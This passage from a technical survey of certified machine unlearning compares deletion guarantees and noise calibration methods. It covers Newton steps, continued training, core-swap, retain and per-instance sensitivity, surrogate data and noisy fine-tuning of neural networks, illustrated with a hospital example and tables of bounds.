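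deletions, and that no group-private procedure can do better by more than a constant factor. If the loss is convex but not strongly so, α replaces √α.

The proof of the second half of that result works by copying records. Suppose a procedure estimates the mean of 10,000 records and is differentially private for groups of 100. It can be run on a dataset of only 100 patients if each record is copied 100 times. The copies don't change the mean, and changing one patient's record now changes 100 rows, which the procedure hides. This makes it an ordinary differentially private procedure for 100 patients, so the known limits on accuracy for a dataset that small apply. A hospital with 10,000 patients that uses such a procedure to cover 100 deletions in advance therefore estimates their mean about as poorly as a hospital with 100 patients that uses ordinary differential privacy.

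Sekhari and colleagues exceeded this limit by using the forget set. Their update takes a Newton step and then adds noise. Its capacity falls with the fourth root of d, the number of weights, instead of the square root, so a model with 10,000 times as many weights can handle a tenth as many deletions instead of a hundredth. They left open whether the capacity had to depend on d at all.

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that unlearning does not imply differential privacy. In its method, the hospital first trains until the weights are very near the lowest point of the loss. After a request, it continues training on the retained data, stops near the lowest point of the retained loss, and adds Gaussian noise. The reference model stops near the same point. The continued training has already removed the influence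 of the deleted records, so the noise only has to hide how far each run stopped from that point.

This also explains why the number of weights, d, drops out. The harm from noise adds up across the weights, so Allouah and colleagues make the variance on each weight proportional to 1/d, which keeps the total fixed. With less noise to mask the remaining distance to the lowest point, the hospital has to get closer to it. But each round of training reduces that distance by a constant factor, so the number of extra rounds grows only with the logarithm of d.

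The table gives the resulting capacities for 10,000 patients, with α = 0.01 and ε = 1. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Method | Capacity with 10 weights | Capacity with 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Group-private training, no update | 316 | 1 |
| Newton step, original analysis | 100 | 32 |
| Newton step, sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 |
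| Continued training plus noise | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 10 weights, the original analysis of the Newton step gives a lower capacity than group privacy. This was due to a weakness in the proof, in which one error term grew with m/n. Regehr and colleagues later reduced that term to (m/n)². Continued training reaches a capacity of about n√α, or a tenth of the patients here. Known limits on estimating a mean from tampered data show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

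Allouah and colleagues also compared their method with private training on synthetic linear regression, deleting 20 of 10,000 records. The private model's error grew almost in proportion to the number of weights.

### Forget sets unlike the retained data

These capacities assume that the forgotten records come from the same population as the rest of the data, but deletion requests may concern errors or deliberately planted records. Allouah and colleagues call such forget sets out-of-distribution and show that a single record can move the trained model arbitrarily far if the slope of the loss is unbounded. For example, if a typing error makes one of 10,000 hospital bills $100 million too high, the mean bill will be $10,000 too high. Subtracting the erroneous bill corrects the mean at once, but training a model back from a distant starting point may take longer than retraining it from scratch.

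For any fixed computing budget, an adversary can choose a record that the hospital can't delete within that budget, so the guaranteed deletion capacity is zero. The limit comes from time rather than accuracy, since continued training eventually reaches the right model and could in principle handle n − 1 deletions.

Allouah and colleagues avoid this by changing the original training. At every step and for every weight, they sort the individual records' gradients, discard the f largest and the f smallest, where f is the number of deletions the hospital wants to allow for, and average the rest. Training then ends near the model for the retained data, however extreme the forgotten records are, and later deletion is fast. The method can delete a constant fraction of the dataset, up to a third if the curvature of the loss doesn't vary too much. In a test with 1,000 records, some with shifted labels,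 unlearning took up to ten times as long without trimming.

Trimming makes unlearning more like DP. The hospital again has to limit the influence of records before it knows which ones it will have to delete, and it has to decide how many deletions to expect. The trimmed model still isn't differentially private, because it doesn't hide the influence that ordinary records keep.

### A corrected proof and the best possible accuracy

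Regehr and colleagues traced a mistake in the published proof by Allouah and colleagues to the step from retained data to new patients. The proof expanded the loss on new patients around the lowest point of the loss on the training sample and treated its slope there as zero, but the two losses have different lowest points. For example, if the mean age is 40 in the sample and 41 in the population, 40 is the best estimate for the sample, but a slightly higher estimate would be better for the population.

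Regehr and colleagues repaired the argument by measuring distances between the models directly, and found that continued training is about as accurate as retraining. Allouah and colleagues report in their corrected version that only numerical constants changed, and the capacity is still about n√α. They now apply the limit on the slope only to the part of the loss that depends on the data.

Regehr and colleagues then worked out the lowest excess risk that any certified update can achieve. Every method has a sampling error of about 1/n, because it uses data from only n patients. Deletion adds a penalty, even with exact retraining, because the patients who leave may differ from those who stay. For example, if the hospital's 100 oldest patients leave, and their mean age is 90, the mean age falls from 40 to 39.5. This shift is proportional to m/n, where m is the number of patients deleted, and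 the penalty is proportional to the square of m/n.

The table gives the penalties for n = 10,000, m = 100 and d = 10, again ignoring constants. Delta is zero, and the sampling error adds another 0.0001 to each.

| Method | Penalty | With epsilon at 1 | With epsilon at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-private training | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
| Newton step plus noise | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.000101 | 0.0001 |
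| Retraining | (m/n)² | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Best possible | (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000085 | 0.00000002 |

The ratio of the DP penalty to the retraining penalty is d²/ε², so it grows quickly with the size of the model. With d = 10 and ε = 1, the ratio is 100. Allowing a positive δ reduces the d² in the DP penalty to d, up to a logarithmic factor. Regehr and colleagues prove that no δ up to 1/5 gives a comparable reduction for unlearning.

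Their proof that no method can beat the last row considers many possible populations. In each, most patients have the value zero, and a small share have one other value that differs between populations. An adversary asks for the deletion of all the patients with non-zero values, which leaves the hospital with a list of zeros whichever population it started with. Certified unlearning then requires the updated models for all the populations to stay close to a single reference distribution, even though each model must lie near its own population's mean to be accurate. The reference distribution must put at least about e^(−ε) of its probability near each mean that the hospital estimates accurately, so the hospital can be accurate for only about e^ε populations. The number of clearly different populations grows exponentially with d, so epsilon has to be large compared with d before the hospital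 can do much better than retraining.

The upper and lower bounds match for estimating a mean. For other smooth, strongly convex losses, they differ by at most a factor that depends on how much the curvature varies.

### Core-swap and the meaning of a large epsilon

To reach the best possible rate, Regehr and colleagues designed an algorithm called core-swap. It works as follows.

1. The hospital computes two models, one from all the data, including the deleted records, and one from the retained data alone. Let r be an upper bound on the distance between them.
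2. With probability η, it picks a random point from a large ball of radius τ + r around the retrained model.
3. Otherwise, it picks a random point from a small ball of radius τ, the core, around the model trained on all the data.

The reference run starts with the retained data and an empty request. Its two models coincide, so both balls lie around the retrained model. A real deletion and the reference therefore share the large ball and differ only in where the core lies. The large ball is wide enough to contain the core in either position, so the reference could have produced any model that a real deletion produces, though perhaps very rarely. The settings are

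τ = r · min(1, 2e^(−ε/(d+2))), and η = 1 / ((e^ε − 1) · (τ/(τ + r))^d + 1).

With this choice of η, the ratio of the two probabilities inside a core is exactly e^ε where the cores don't overlap. Core-swap therefore meets the definition with δ = 0 and uses all of the permitted ε.

For a model with 10 weights and an epsilon of 1, 2e^(−1/12) is 1.84, so the minimum is 1 and τ equals r. Then τ/(τ + r) is ½, its tenth power is 1/1,024, and η = 1/(1.718/1,024 + 1), or 0.998. The hospital therefore almost always picks a point from a ball around the retrained model, and that ball is twice as wide as the largest effect the deletion could have had. Publishing the retrained model itself would do at least as well, with no noise and an epsilon of zero.

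When epsilon is 50, 2e^(−50/12) is 0.031, so the core is tiny. The fraction is 0.0301, and its tenth power is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying by e^50, which is about 5.2 × 10²¹, gives 3.1 million, so η is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The hospital returns a model very close to the one trained on all the data, including the deleted records, except about three times in ten million.

The certificate is still valid, but a patient would no longer call what it describes deletion. If the request changed the model by more than the width of a core, an observer who knows the retained data can compute the retrained model and see that the published one lies elsewhere. The reference would land there with probability about 2 × 10⁻²², so the observer can be practically certain that the hospital used the deleted records. Core-swap also saves no computing time, because it retrains the model to know where to put the large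 ball.

Private training calibrated through group privacy to an epsilon of 50 for 100 patients would give each patient an epsilon of 0.5, which limits an observer who starts at even odds to 62% confidence about any one patient. The core-swap certificate, by contrast, allows an epsilon of 50 even if only one patient leaves.

Regehr and colleagues were also concerned about algorithms that exploit the definition. Earlier work judged accuracy only after a deletion, so the best algorithm under that standard checks whether its dataset is smaller than expected and, if so, returns a deliberately noisy model that the results of real deletions can easily match. Regehr and colleagues think this violates the spirit of unlearning, so they require this reference model to be accurate too. Core-swap meets the stricter requirement but still leaves the deleted records' influence in place when epsilon is 50.

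Huang and Canonne note that deployed private systems commonly use an epsilon well above 1. For certified unlearning, the danger of a large epsilon depends on the size of the model. Within the class of losses that Regehr and colleagues study, a model with a million weights would need an epsilon of around a million before any update could be much more accurate than retraining. At any epsilon small enough to protect a patient, a certified update can save the hospital only computing time and storage.

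## How large the noise must be

In the regression example of Guo and colleagues, a leftover weight of 0.001 reveals the deleted record unless the noise is large relative to that weight. If both models carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the leftover weight is ten standard deviations from zero and easy to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.0053, the Gaussian formula gives a certificate with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. A standard deviation of 5.3 would give the same certificate for a leftover weight of 1.

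The guarantee therefore depends on the ratio of the noise to the leftover error. A hospital can't measure that error without retraining, so it needs a provable upper bound, and a looser bound requires more noise.

### The error that a Newton step leaves

Guo and colleagues proved such a bound for linear models with a convex loss. Their training procedure minimises

L(w) = the sum of the n records' losses + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

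where the last term penalises large weights and lambda sets its strength. When a patient leaves, the hospital takes a Newton step, which multiplies her record's gradient by the inverse curvature of the retained loss.

The slope of the retained loss is zero only at the retrained weights, so the slope that remains after the update, called the gradient residual, measures how far the updated weights are from the retrained ones. For records whose features have length at most 1, Guo and colleagues bound it as follows.

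1. Before the update, the slope of the retained loss has length at most 2C, where C is the steepest slope that one record's loss can have. The record's own loss accounts for one C and its share of the penalty for the other.
2. The retained loss has a curvature of at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so the Newton step moves the weights by at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)).
3. If the curvature were constant, the step would land exactly on the minimum. Instead it can change by up to γ(n − 1) per unit of distance, where γ describes the loss function. The slope left over is at most γ(n − 1) times the square of the step, which is 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

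For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With λ = 0.01 and 100,001 records, it equals 0.1. Without the update, the slope could be as large as 2, so the update cuts the required noise by a factor of twenty. For a hospital with about 10,000 patients, the bound is 1, and the update only halves the noise. Below about 5,000 patients, the bound exceeds 2 and no longer justifies adding less noise.

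Least-squares regression needs no noise. Its curvature doesn't depend on the weights, so γ is zero and the Newton step produces exactly the retrained model, just as one patient's age can be removed exactly from a mean.

For other losses, the hospital adds its noise during training, as a random linear term b·w in the loss. This term tilts the loss slightly in a random direction. Suppose the Newton step leaves a residual u. The updated weights are then the exact minimum of a loss with the tilt b − u, so retraining would have produced the same model if it had drawn b − u instead of b. When the noise is much wider than the residual bound, the two draws are almost equally likely, and an observer can't tell which one occurred. For Gaussian noise, the required standard deviation is

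σ = residual bound × √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε.

When epsilon is 1 and delta is 0.0001, the square root is about 4.4. With a residual bound of 0.1, sigma must then be 0.44. Without the update, it would have to be 8.8. A tilt of 0.44 in one direction moves the weights by less than 0.0005, because the curvature is at least λn, which is about 1,000.

The Newton step corrects the model properly only if training has reached the minimum. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé tested what happens when training stops early in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026). They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty, so a fully trained model would have needed no noise. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an epsilon of about 4,000. It became competitive with their method only after about 5,000 steps.

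### How many removals the noise covers

The residuals of successive removals add up. After one removal, the updated weights exactly minimize a slightly tilted loss, so the next Newton step again starts from a minimum and adds its own residual. After T removals, the total is at most T times the bound for one. The sigma the hospital chooses during training therefore limits the total residual. In the example above, a sigma of 4.4 allows a total of 1, which covers ten removals at 0.1 each before the hospital has to retrain.

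Removing the ten records in a single step saves time but uses far more of the budget. The bound for a batch grows with the square of its size because the hospital computes the curvature only once, at the original weights. For these ten records, the bound would be about 10 instead of 1.

These are worst-case figures. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound from the Newton step the hospital actually takes. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower, though still far above the true residual, and it allowed correspondingly more removals before retraining. It varied greatly between records and was largest for oddly shaped digits and smallest for typical ones, presumably because a model has to memorise the details of an unusual record. The noise stays at the level chosen in training, so removing an unusual record only brings the next retraining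 closer.

Guo and colleagues timed the method on four tasks.

| Task | What the certificate covers | Time per removal | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | The whole linear model | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Photographs of scenes | A linear layer on features learned from public data | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews | A linear layer on features learned from public data | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
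| House numbers | A linear layer and the private network beneath it | 0.27 s | More than 1.5 hours |

The scene classifier was trained on a million images. With epsilon at 1, it could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Users get the less accurate model from the first day. The certificate also does not cover the network that computes the features, which is acceptable only if nobody will ask to have that network's training images removed.

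For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues had no public data to learn features from, so they trained the feature network with differential privacy and applied Newton steps only to the last layer. The epsilons of the two parts add up. At a total epsilon of about 0.1, with ten removals covered, this model was 71.2% accurate. A network trained privately from end to end was 22.7% accurate, because every layer had the heavier noise that DP requires.

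The method doesn't extend to the inner layers of a network, whose loss isn't convex. It also has to invert a matrix with one row per weight, and the amount of computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Noise fitted to the retained data

The worst-case bound above uses lambda as the minimum curvature, because the penalty guarantees that much for any dataset. The hospital's own data may curve the loss far more. DP can't exploit this, since it has to hold for every dataset, but unlearning compares two models that share the same retained data. Heinzler and colleagues use this to set the noise by the retain sensitivity,

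RS(R) = the largest value of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records.

Here f is whatever the hospital computes before it adds noise, which may be the trained model or, if the hospital runs an update, the updated model.

This much noise is enough. In a real deletion, the hospital holds R ∪ F and the request F, so it can work out R and compute sigma from RS(R). The reference run starts from R with an empty request and computes the same sigma. The two outputs are therefore bell curves of equal width, and their centres lie at most RS(R) apart because the actual forget set F is one of the sets Z in the definition. The Gaussian formula then gives the certificate. Noise far below this level would fail, because some set Z would put the centres too far apart for that noise to hide the difference.

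The choice of sensitivity can matter a lot for a median. Suppose 9,999 patients remain after a deletion, with ages between 0 and 100, and neighbouring ages near the middle of the sorted list differ by 0.01 years. One extra patient can move the median at most halfway to the next age, or 0.005 years. In the worst dataset, one patient can move it by 50 years. For example, the median age of 5,000 newborns and 4,999 centenarians is 0, and adding one more centenarian raises it to 50. The table gives the noise for an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million.

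| Sensitivity | Patients covered | Largest movement | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 | 50 years | 265 years |
| Retain | 1 | 0.005 years | 10 days |
| Global | 100 | 100 years | 530 years |
| Retain | 100 | 0.5 years | 2.6 years |

The gain would be small for the mean age. If the retained mean is 40, one extra patient can move it by at most 0.006 years, compared with 0.01 years in the worst case.

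The example of newborns and centenarians also shows that DP can't use this noise, because the amount of noise can reveal whether a record is present. A hospital with 5,001 newborns and 4,999 centenarians has a median age of 0. No single extra patient can change that, so the retain sensitivity is zero and the hospital publishes exactly 0. Without one of the newborns, the median is still 0, but the retain sensitivity rises to 50 years and the noise to 265. Anyone who sees a figure other than 0 then knows that this newborn's record is absent.

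Unlearning instead compares two outputs based on the same remaining patients. If the newborn's parents ask for deletion, both outputs use the data of 5,000 newborns and 4,999 centenarians, and both have noise of 265 years. The width of the noise does reveal something about the remaining patients, but the certificate is not meant to protect them.

For a model trained without any update, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most mL/(nλ_R), where L is an upper bound on the slope of one record's loss and λ_R is the smallest curvature of the average retained loss. DP-style calibration would use λ instead of λ_R. Heinzler and colleagues measured the smallest curvature that the records alone contribute in three datasets. With those measurements, their formula for least squares gives these reductions in noise.

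| Dataset | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes in California | 1.05 times less | 5.8 times less | 481 times less |
| Wine quality | 1.01 times less | 1.7 times less | 71 times less |
| Handwritten digits, compressed to 50 numbers each | 1.00 times less | 1.2 times less | 21 times less |

The gain appears when the penalty is weak, which often gives the best predictions. With no penalty, the global bound is infinite, but the retain bound stays finite as long as the loss on the records curves in every direction.

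A Newton step magnifies the effect, because its error bound is proportional to 1/λ_R³. If the retained loss curves ten times as sharply as the penalty guarantees, the hospital needs a thousandth of the noise. Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits. At small penalties, noise set by global sensitivity reduced the classifier to nearly random guesses, while noise set by retain sensitivity left it close to a retrained classifier.

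They first had to compress each image to between 15 and 50 numbers. Some directions in the original images hardly vary from one picture to the next, so the smallest curvature is close to zero and using retain sensitivity has almost no benefit. Even within the compressed range, the smallest curvature fell from 0.0251 with 15 numbers to 0.0002 with 50. When the penalty is negligible, the Newton bound grows with the inverse cube of this curvature, so the drop requires at least a million times more noise. Having many weights therefore makes the Newton step harder to certify as well as slower to compute.

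The reductions also depend on how extreme the worst case is. Heinzler and colleagues tested this by computing the smallest total weight of links that can connect every point of a network. In a network of migration flows within Austria, 95% of the links have weights of at most 40, but the heaviest has 28,010. Global sensitivity covers the replacement of a link that heavy, so retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude lower. In a network of ratings among Bitcoin traders, the weights range only from 1 to 21, and the two sensitivities were nearly equal.

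A hospital that already trains with DP can get a stronger deletion guarantee without changing its model. Suppose training gives each patient an epsilon of 0.1, so that group privacy gives a hundred patients an epsilon of 10. If the retain sensitivity for those hundred patients is a tenth of the global sensitivity for a hundred, the same noise is enough to certify their deletion with an epsilon of 1.

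The method assumes that the hospital still holds all the retained data. The hospital also has to compute the retain sensitivity for each retained set, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do this in less time than retraining would take.

### Noise fitted to the deleted record

Retain sensitivity still covers the worst record that could have been deleted, although most patients barely affect the model. It is tempting to measure the influence of the patient who actually leaves and add only as much noise as she needs. Heinzler and colleagues warn that this breaks the standard certificate. The reference run starts from the retained data alone, so it has no way to arrive at a noise level that depends on her. (Fisher forgetting avoids the problem by shaping its noise with the curvature of the retained loss.)

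If the noise is scaled to the deleted record, its size can reveal whose record was deleted. Suppose Anna's record is typical and needs noise of 1, while Ben has a rare disease and his record needs noise of 10. An observer who knows the retained data can compute roughly what the model's weights would be without noise. With more than a thousand published weights, the observer can easily estimate how widely they scatter around those values, and infer from a wide scatter that Ben's record was deleted. The leak therefore exposes people with unusual records, who may have the most reason to ask for deletion.

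Benarroch and colleagues use this calibration anyway and change the definition to allow it. Their reference run uses the same noise level as the real deletion, even though that level depends on the forget set, so the certificate applies only to one dataset and one request.

A record's influence can be measured during training. At every step, the record moves the weights by the step size times the length of its gradient, and each later step shrinks the earlier moves by a factor c. The sum of what remains is an upper bound on the distance between the trained model and one trained without the record. If a record moves the weights by 0.001 at each step and c is 0.99, the sum levels off at 0.1. A record that moves them a tenth as far has a sum of 0.01 and needs a tenth of the noise. When training is free of noise, a hospital can keep this running sum for every patient by storing one number for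 each. The model contains no noise until someone requests a deletion. The hospital then trains it briefly on the retained data, adding noise at each step.

If training is noisy, the pushes are random, so nobody can compute them exactly in advance. Benarroch and colleagues solved this case only for ridge regression, where they bound each push with high probability and include the probability that the bound fails in delta.

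The test of the method used 38,400 patches of indoor photographs and a ridge regression that predicts how far away each patch is. Noise fitted to a single record was a median of 11 times lower than the level needed to certify every record, and at least 2 times lower for 98.9% of records. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise for five sample records ranged from 3.8 to 38.2.

The lower noise made predictions more accurate. At the same epsilon, the typical error after deleting one of these records was mostly between 0.8 and 3.0 metres. It was 4.5 metres when Benarroch and colleagues applied one noise level to everyone, and 3.7 to 3.9 metres when they trained with DP. Before any deletion, the model's error on its training data was about 0.8 metres. The five records came from the 93% with the smaller gradients, so the comparison leaves out the patients for whom the method helps least.

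When the hospital fits the noise to each record, it loses the 2ε limit on telling Anna from Ben, because that limit relied on a shared reference model and the two now have different ones. The certificate still limits how well an observer can tell whether the model once depended on Ben, given the noise level. It doesn't limit what the noise level itself reveals, and it doesn't cover a sequence of requests.

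Randomising the noise level can't fix this. Benarroch and colleagues show that if the level has to be indistinguishable between any two patients, with an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, every patient must receive the worst-case noise at least 90% of the time, which removes almost all of the saving.

The hospital does better to fix a short list of noise levels in advance, each twice the last, and round the noise for each request up to the next level. This at most doubles the noise. In the experiment, seven levels would have covered all the records, so the level used would have revealed less than three bits about who left. The limit of 2ε holds again for two patients who share a level.

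### Bounds that rest on estimates

All these calibrations require data that a hospital may no longer have. It may have bought its model from a company, or retention rules may have forced it to destroy the original records. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, replace the missing records with a surrogate dataset, such as similar public data. They still need the gradient and curvature of the forgotten records, but they take the curvature of the remaining records from the surrogate. They then take a Newton step and add Gaussian noise.

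The error bound has two parts: the usual error of the Newton step and the error from using the surrogate's curvature. When the surrogate and original datasets are equally large, the second part and the noise it requires are proportional to the total variation distance between the datasets' distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A surrogate from the same distribution therefore requires no extra noise.

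The certificate would hold if the hospital knew the distance, but without the original records the hospital has to estimate it. Basaran and colleagues make this estimate in several steps.

1. They train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare its predictions with those of the original model.
2. They use the original classifier to generate artificial inputs that resemble its lost training data.
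3. They train another network to measure how far these inputs differ from the surrogate ones.
4. They convert the result, an estimate of the KL divergence, into a limit on the total variation distance.

Each step can go wrong. The third uses a network to search for the function that best separates the two sets of inputs. If the network misses that function, the estimated distance will be too small, and the hospital would add too little noise. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance may weaken the guarantee.

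The constants in the bound, such as the minimum curvature, were tuned for each experiment instead of proved. The Newton part of the bound divides by the cube of the minimum curvature, so overstating that curvature by a factor of two makes this part eight times too small.

Underestimating the error weakens the guarantee more than one might expect. Suppose the hospital sets its noise for an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, but the true error exceeds its bound. The exact condition for Gaussian noise then gives the guarantee that actually holds.

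| True error divided by the claimed bound | True epsilon, with delta at one in a million | True delta, with epsilon at 1 | Best guess from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.000000003 | 54% correct |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.0008 | 57% correct |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 68% correct |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.47 | 83% correct |

The first row is below 1 because the usual formula has some slack. After that, epsilon grows slightly faster than the error, while delta grows much faster. If the bound is too small by a factor of two, delta is already hundreds of times what the hospital stated.

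Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, Basaran and colleagues' model classified 77.2% of test images correctly, against 77.3% for a version with access to the original data and 76.9% for full retraining. A membership inference attack on the forgotten images did no better than chance. But according to the second row of the table, even the best possible attack on a certificate that is wrong by a factor of two would succeed only 57% of the time. The hospital would need the retrained model to measure the shortfall directly, and nobody can train that model without the original records.

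## Certified noise in neural networks and its cost in accuracy

The Newton step that Guo and colleagues certified needs a convex loss with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and two training runs can end at points that are far apart.

There is also no usable general bound on how far apart the two models end up. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. Where the loss curves downwards, a training step of size η can multiply the distance between two nearby models by up to 1 + ηL. If ηL is 0.1, a hundred such steps can magnify a small difference almost 14,000 times, and noise wide enough to cover the result would destroy the network's accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, calls non-convexity a key barrier and lists several attempts to apply the Newton step to deep networks by approximating the inverse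 curvature. At least one of these still requires knowing the smallest curvature at a unique best model.

### Clipping in place of a bound

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, replaced the missing bound with clipping, which shortens any vector that exceeds a set length. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, starts from the original weights w and trains on the retained data:

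w₀ = clip(w, C₀)

w₍ₜ₊₁₎ = wₜ − η · (clip(gₜ, C₁) + λwₜ) + noise.

Here gₜ is the gradient on a batch of retained data, λ pulls the weights towards zero, and the noise added to each weight has standard deviation σ. The reference run follows the same rule but starts from a model retrained without the forget set.

After clipping, both starting points lie within C₀ of zero, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. Each step multiplies this gap by 1 − ηλ and adds at most 2ηC₁ from the two clipped gradients. These bounds hold for any loss and any original training procedure.

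The noise hides the gap a little at a time. Suppose the gap is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Covering the whole gap with one draw costs ½ nat of KL divergence, by the g²/(2s) formula from the 2019 argument. Now imagine shifting the second run's noise by 0.1 towards the first run at each of ten steps. The runs meet at the end, each shift costs only 0.005 nats, and the total is 0.05. With lambda at zero, this reasoning gives

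σ = 3√(ln(1/δ)) · (C₀ + ηC₁T) / (ε√T)

for T steps. The table works this out for C₀ = C₁ = 1, η = 0.01, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001.

| Steps | Gap to hide | Noise per step | Noise accumulated over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0 | 20.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5 | 50.9 |

The noise per step is lowest at C₀/(ηC₁) steps, here 100. Output perturbation, a baseline that adds noise just once to the clipped weights, would need a standard deviation of 9.7. Noisy fine-tuning uses about a fifth of that at each step, but the noise from all 100 steps has a combined standard deviation roughly twice as large as the baseline's. It can therefore preserve accuracy only if training offsets the effect of the noise along the way, and a hundred clipped steps of length 0.01 can move the weights by at most 1. Most of the recovery has to come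 afterwards, when the hospital trains normally on the retained data, without noise or clipping. That training doesn't use the forget set, so it can't weaken the certificate.

A second version clips the weights themselves to a radius C₂ at every step and then adds noise. Clipping leaves the two models at most 2C₂ apart, however far apart they were before, and the noise makes their distributions overlap. With an epsilon of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.34 times C₂, each step multiplies delta by about 0.32, so delta falls from 1 to below 0.00001 in eleven steps.

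### How much of the original model survives

Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a small convolutional network with about 20,000 weights. They counted the epochs (passes through the data) each method needed to reach a given test accuracy.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning, clipped gradients | Noisy fine-tuning, clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
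| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target accuracy rises, and even the highest target is low for CIFAR-10. Koloskova and colleagues concede that full retraining may be better for anyone with enough computing power.

They attribute the head start to useful information that survives the noise, but their settings make this doubtful. In the 25-epoch run with output perturbation, they clipped the weight vector to a length of 0.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 to every weight. Across 20,000 weights, that noise vector is about 137 long. Starting from zero and adding the same noise would have changed the probability of any later outcome by at most four percentage points. Output perturbation still beat retraining by five epochs, so its advantage can hardly have come from the original model. The random weights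 may simply have been a better starting point than the standard initialisation. The noise is also far larger than the original weights in one of the listed runs with clipped gradients, where the pull towards zero shrinks those weights to a length of at most 0.01 and the accumulated noise is about 42 long.

The listed noise levels are also too small for the stated certificate. In one single-step run on handwritten digits, the two models can be 0.040 apart before noise with a standard deviation of 0.028 is added. Under the exact condition for Gaussian noise, this gives an epsilon of about 6.6 at a delta of 0.00001, but Koloskova and colleagues state an epsilon of 1. The multi-step runs have the same ratio of gap to noise. The calculation appears to omit the factor for delta, but only for clipped gradients. Output perturbation got the full noise for an epsilon of 1, which biases the comparison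 against it.

The same correction applies to the test of different epsilons. Accuracy fell noticeably at a stated epsilon of 0.1 and hardly differed between 1 and 10, but the noise in those runs supports epsilons of about 1.8, 6.6 and 28, respectively. This changes what the experiments show about how much accuracy is lost with a strong certificate, but doesn't affect the theorem.

Koloskova and colleagues also tried a larger network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on public photographs, and retrained only a three-layer head. Noisy fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. When most of the network needs no unlearning, retraining the rest is so quick that noisy fine-tuning saves little time.

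### Why a certificate for every starting point saves so little

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general reason for the small savings. The clipping certificate covers any two starting points, and one of them could be an untrained network. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning from the trained model gives a good classifier in 90% of runs. With an epsilon of 1 and a tiny delta, the same number of steps from an untrained network fails in at most about 27% of runs (2.718 × 10%). Retraining from scratch could then produce a good model just as fast.

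Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that this is a tension more than an impossibility proof. The argument assumes that succeeding in 73% of runs takes about as long as succeeding in 90%. It also gives no useful bound when epsilon is large. At an epsilon of 6.6, the factor is 735 and the bound on failures exceeds 100%.

Unlearning only has to hide the difference between the original model and the retrained one, and these may be much closer than 2C₀. Dolgova and Stich therefore drop the first clipping step and size the noise by the distance between those two models. To estimate this distance in advance, they train ten pairs of models with the same seeds and data order, replacing a random 10% of one model's training records in each pair with retained ones, and use a high value from the ten distances.

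Ten pairs are too few to support the reported delta. Even if the hospital uses the largest of the ten distances, the next pair has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. A delta of 0.00001 would require about 100,000 pairs, or a proof. Dolgova and Stich present the certificate as conditional on the estimate and show how to recompute epsilon if the estimate is too low. If the true distance is twice the estimate, an epsilon of 50 becomes about 140.

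### Noise in one subspace at a time

Using the estimated distance wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a length of about σ√d. In a network with millions of weights, this is much larger than any clipped training step. On ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, standard noisy fine-tuning reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps didn't restore it.

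Dolgova and Stich divide the space of weights into k perpendicular blocks. They add noise to one block while freezing the rest, then move to the next, and finish with ordinary training. The noise on each weight is as wide as before, but with four blocks the noise vector added at each step is half as long. The proof adds up the privacy losses of the blocks. The total stays unchanged only if the distance between the two models is spread about evenly over the blocks, which choosing the blocks at random should roughly ensure.

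The results below are for ViT-Tiny with two blocks and a random 10% of the data removed. The last column shows the best guess the certificate would allow an observer who starts from even odds, if the bound were tight.

| Epsilon | Lowest accuracy during unlearning | Accuracy after further training | Best guess the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.8% | 88.5% | 98% |
| 50 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
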